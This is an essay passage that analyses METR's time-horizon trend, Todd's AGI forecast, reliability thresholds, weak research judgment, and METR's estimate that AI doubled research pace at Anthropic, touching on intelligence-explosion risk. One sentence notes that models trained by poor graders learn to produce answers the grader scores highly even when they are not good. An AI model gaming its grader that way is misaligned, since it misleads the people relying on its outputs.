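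The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning mattered less than this argument assumes. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed arguments that scaling it up might bring an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps. If scaling up reinforcement learning sped up progress only moderately, the end of that scaling may slow it only moderately.

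Naam thinks the trend already looks much weaker outside the benchmark. He finds that on tasks from OpenAI's staff, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. This is evidence about how well METR's tasks represent real work, and the trend on those tasks could still continue at the same rate.

### Why growth might speed up

Kokotajlo expects superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Like Todd, he thinks an AI that can do very long tasks needs few new skills to do even longer ones. And if AI will eventually match people at tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which ordinary exponential growth never achieves.

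The arithmetic is simple. If the next doubling takes T months and each one after that is shorter by a fraction r, all the remaining doublings together take T/r months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling, this gives:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 months | Never |
| 5% | 18 months | 6 years |
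| 10% | 16 months | 3 years |
| 15% | 14 months | 2 years |

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied to Kokotajlo that the dates depend heavily on a parameter for which there is little data. Nobody could tell 5% from 15% using a few years of noisy measurements, yet the difference moves the date in the last column by four years. It matters much less for Todd's argument, which needs horizons of a month or a year, and the dates in the middle column vary by only six months.

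So far the graph offers limited support for a continuing acceleration. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, included a superexponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of that year. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the line. Todd's figure for September 2026 was still only three hours. The doubling time did fall from about seven months to about four, but a single speed-up around 2024 would explain that as well as a steady acceleration would.

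Cotra gives a more concrete reason why the line might bend upward. Companies routinely split a six-month software project among several people, though they couldn't usefully do this with the debugging of one failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a longer project and assign pieces of it to others, so the project's total length might stop mattering. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough that they could keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

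*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that measuring time horizons at a fixed success rate hides some of the progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could match them at every length and still fall below 50% on long ones. Using human success rates as the standard, the author expected AI to reach human level on METR's software tasks during 2026. This estimate depends on how often METR's human testers succeeded, and they had a financial reason to give up early. The author agrees that METR needs better human baselines, but finds that a stronger baseline delays the date only from early to late 2026.

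The most direct evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to three times, and that most of the increase is probably due to AI doing AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

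This is the feedback loop in Todd's fourth premise, several years before he expected the inputs to run short. But outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. The time-horizon graph shows a smaller change, from a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on TH1.1 to about 110 days with TH2, and the new tasks could account for some of that.

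### Straight lines on a graph

Todd's maxim for trends like this one is "don't bet against straight lines on a graph". It has been a good warning against predicting a slowdown too early, since a prediction in March 2025 that the doublings were about to stop would have been wrong.

The maxim is less helpful for deciding which line to trust. In March 2025, a line through all the models in METR's data doubled every seven months, while a steeper line through only the 2024 models doubled every 143 days. For November 2026, the first line implied a horizon of about seven hours and the second about 19 hours, and both were too low. Todd also follows the maxim only up to a point, since he expects the line to flatten around 2030.

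Todd's original forecast still has a lot of room for error. If the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true figure is about 17 hours. Even if the doubling time also went back to seven months, the horizon would pass two working weeks in the spring of 2028 and a working month that autumn. Starting from 17 hours, doublings would have to take longer than about 11 months for Todd to be wrong about two-week tasks by the end of 2028, at least on software tasks like METR's. That is slower than the average since 2019.

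## Whether long time horizons would mean AGI

If the trend holds, AI will complete month-long software tasks in about 2028. Todd's forecast of AGI also relies on his last two premises, that such an AI would work much like an employee and that it could speed up AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph online often imply, and sometimes state, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says on its measurements page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

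### Tidy tasks and messy work

Cole Wyeth's LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (April 2025) objected that readers were treating a result about benchmark tasks as grounds for expecting AGI by 2030. A month later, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) why models that could already do some of METR's hour-long tasks weren't doing the ten-minute tasks in ordinary jobs. Ho answered that horizons vary greatly between fields, that employers often need much better than 50% reliability, and that real tasks come bundled together and are hard to hand over one at a time. Adam Scholl's *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) doubted that human working time gives a coherent measure of what AI can do. Scholl also thought that choosing tasks a program can score favours the kind of work models are good at.

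In his October 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd accepts that AI is worse at messy tasks that lack clear success criteria or need a lot of context. But he replies that METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set, and in other fields. AI's performance on messy work would then follow the same kind of trend from a lower starting point.

METR's data support Todd over a narrow range. In the 2025 paper, METR scored its longer tasks for messiness from 0 to 16, with a point for each feature such as irreversible mistakes or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. However, the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR therefore observed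 the similar pace only on tasks tidier than much of the work Todd wants to extrapolate to.

Automatic scoring can overstate the models' abilities, even within software. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. In one follow-up, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. Some changes ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code.

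METR's July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields. On science questions, competition maths and programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

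If two kinds of work improve at the same rate, even a large gap between them is only a delay:

| Horizon shorter by a factor of | Delay if it doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 40 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months |

Todd projects that AI will complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability in August 2028. For work where AI's time horizon is 100 times shorter, it would reach the same point in late 2030, and where the horizon is 1,000 times shorter, at the end of 2031. A thousandfold gap is plausible, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. These dates also assume that horizons keep doubling every four months throughout, but Todd expects progress to slow around 2030.

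Todd also cites evidence from work that a program can't score. In a New York Times test in March 2026, most people preferred AI writing to that of novelists such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January that AI's reports were garbage after the first few sentences. By May he was saying that agents did in hours or days what had taken his staff with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. This is good evidence that AI is improving outside code and maths. It's weaker evidence that AI can carry out whole projects, because readers can compare two passages in minutes and Griffin didn't say that AI was choosing what to investigate.

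### Half the time or four times in five

By September 2026 the best models' 50% horizons had passed 16 hours, while Todd put their 80% horizon at three hours. The two figures are consistent because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. A model can succeed at some two-day tasks and still fail at some that take an afternoon, and those failures lower its 80% horizon.

How useful a 50% success rate is to an employer depends largely on how long checking takes. Suppose a worker gives every task to an agent, checks the results and redoes the failures from scratch. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, an agent that succeeds half the time leaves the worker with 70% of the original work: 20% for checking and 50% for redoing. At 80% success, 40% of the work remains. But if checking takes half as long as the task, an agent that succeeds half the time saves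 no work. Good automated tests make checking quick, which probably helps explain why AI became so useful for coding first. In all these cases, the employer still needs the worker to redo the failures.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, so requiring higher reliability would add a further delay. At four months per doubling, a fivefold gap takes about nine months to close. On a typical METR curve (β = 0.6), the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would be 99% reliable only on 12-minute tasks. Todd's milestone of month-long tasks would move from August 2028 at 80% to about May 2030 at 99%. The 99% figures are extrapolated from the curve, because METR can't yet measure reliability that high.

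### Judgment

Turning gaps into delays assumes that the weaker abilities are improving at a similar rate. That assumption is weakest for judgment, such as deciding which problem to work on or whether an argument is good. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

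METR then tested this side of research more directly. In September, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of conceptual reasoning and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. In November, Kinniment and colleagues also measured models on tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

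Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, though METR's own wording differs. The objection to Todd requires only that models are much weaker at designing evaluations than at coding.

The philosophy test raises a more specific problem for Todd. He expects reinforcement learning to work for business strategy and writing too, though more slowly, because AI can grade the answers. He argues that it's easier to tell whether a strategy is good than to come up with one. But scoring arguments is this kind of grading, and a model trained by a poor grader learns to produce answers that the grader scores highly, even if they aren't good.

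In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness in judging AI safety research. They asked experienced researchers to rate AI-generated proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

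However, some kinds of research judgment are improving quickly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) cite analyses which find that AI already beats human experts at steering its own research, and that this ability has been doubling every three months since late 2025. In their own test on political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

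AI may therefore become very good at working out how to answer questions before it is good at choosing them. That would fit Todd's picture of a manager directing hundreds of digital workers, but it is further from AGI as he defines it, because choosing questions is also a cognitive task.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam compares the graph with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does real work inside the companies. Naam uses estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR-style time horizons. Todd had posted an extrapolation of this kind. At 80% success, the estimated horizons for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177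 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Some of the gap comes from the conversion. Todd's article gives an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's tasks for the same month, about a ninth of 26.7 hours. The internal figures are one-fifteenth and one-twentieth of those three hours.

The rest may depend partly on whose time the companies count. On real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is how long an employee who knows the project would take, a newcomer might need 1 to 3.6 hours. METR's horizons measure newcomers' time, so this could account for the whole difference at OpenAI and most of it at Google.

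Naam also addresses the criticism that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them are, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter on a typical METR curve.

The two measures therefore aren't directly comparable, and Naam's ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But Naam's figures are more relevant to an employer who wants to replace experienced staff, because they measure tasks by how long those staff would take. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes 9.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that length in December 2029, 16 months later than Todd projects from METR's tasks. At seven months per doubling, it would take until May 2032.

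Todd already allows for a large gap between benchmark tasks and real work. He expects a model that can do year-long coding tasks to manage only days or weeks of messier work. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the messier work takes between three days and two weeks, the messier tasks are 25 to 80 times shorter, a range that includes Naam's ratios of 33 and 41.

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October. This is harder to reconcile with the graph, because a constant difference in context or a constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain slow growth. But METR's trend implies only about one doubling in four months, and employees may give better models harder jobs. A year or two of such data would be a much stronger test.

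Todd prefers revenue as evidence of AI's real-world value. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argues that prices are more likely to understate that value than overstate it, because open-source models compete so fiercely. It also notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so some of the overall acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share. The spending shows that companies find AI useful even though it can reliably do only short tasks. But they would also pay a lot for an excellent tool that fell short of AGI, and the sceptic expects revenue to keep growing until AI has automated the tasks that are easy to check.

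### Faster research at Anthropic

AI could speed up AI research without being able to replace a researcher. METR tried to measure that speed-up directly in its November assessment, which put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

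The main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

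This supports Todd's conclusion without relying on the graph. He has to infer from the graph that an AI with a long enough horizon could do research, and then that this would speed up progress. If AI has already doubled the pace at Anthropic, it matters much less whether the AI worked on month-long projects or thousands of 12-minute tasks, or whether people still chose the questions.

Cotra, who wasn't part of METR's project, calculates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root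 of labour when computing power is fixed, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost.

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, however, so it shares the graph's main weakness. Lorica thinks it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex real-world work. The redactions also make the role of AI hard to check. Anthropic told METR that they were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models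 was low.

Doubling the pace of research is also much less than automating it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the Anthropic assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He takes it as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, a process he calls an intelligence explosion.

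The second conclusion depends on whether the feedback loop can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson divides the loop into three steps:

1. **Better models provide more research labour.** He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he did, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more extra labour than he expected.
2. **More labour increases the total research effort.** He has revised this only slightly. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
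3. **More effort produces better models.** He thinks this is a bit stronger than before, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

Davidson made a stronger claim about the second step in a first version, posted on LessWrong six days earlier. He wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. In both versions, he concludes that the question could still go either way.

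Todd's case for AGI by about 2030 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In his first version, Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. At that pace, work that lags coding by 27 months would catch up in 9 to 14 months, provided the faster progress extends to messy work and judgment.
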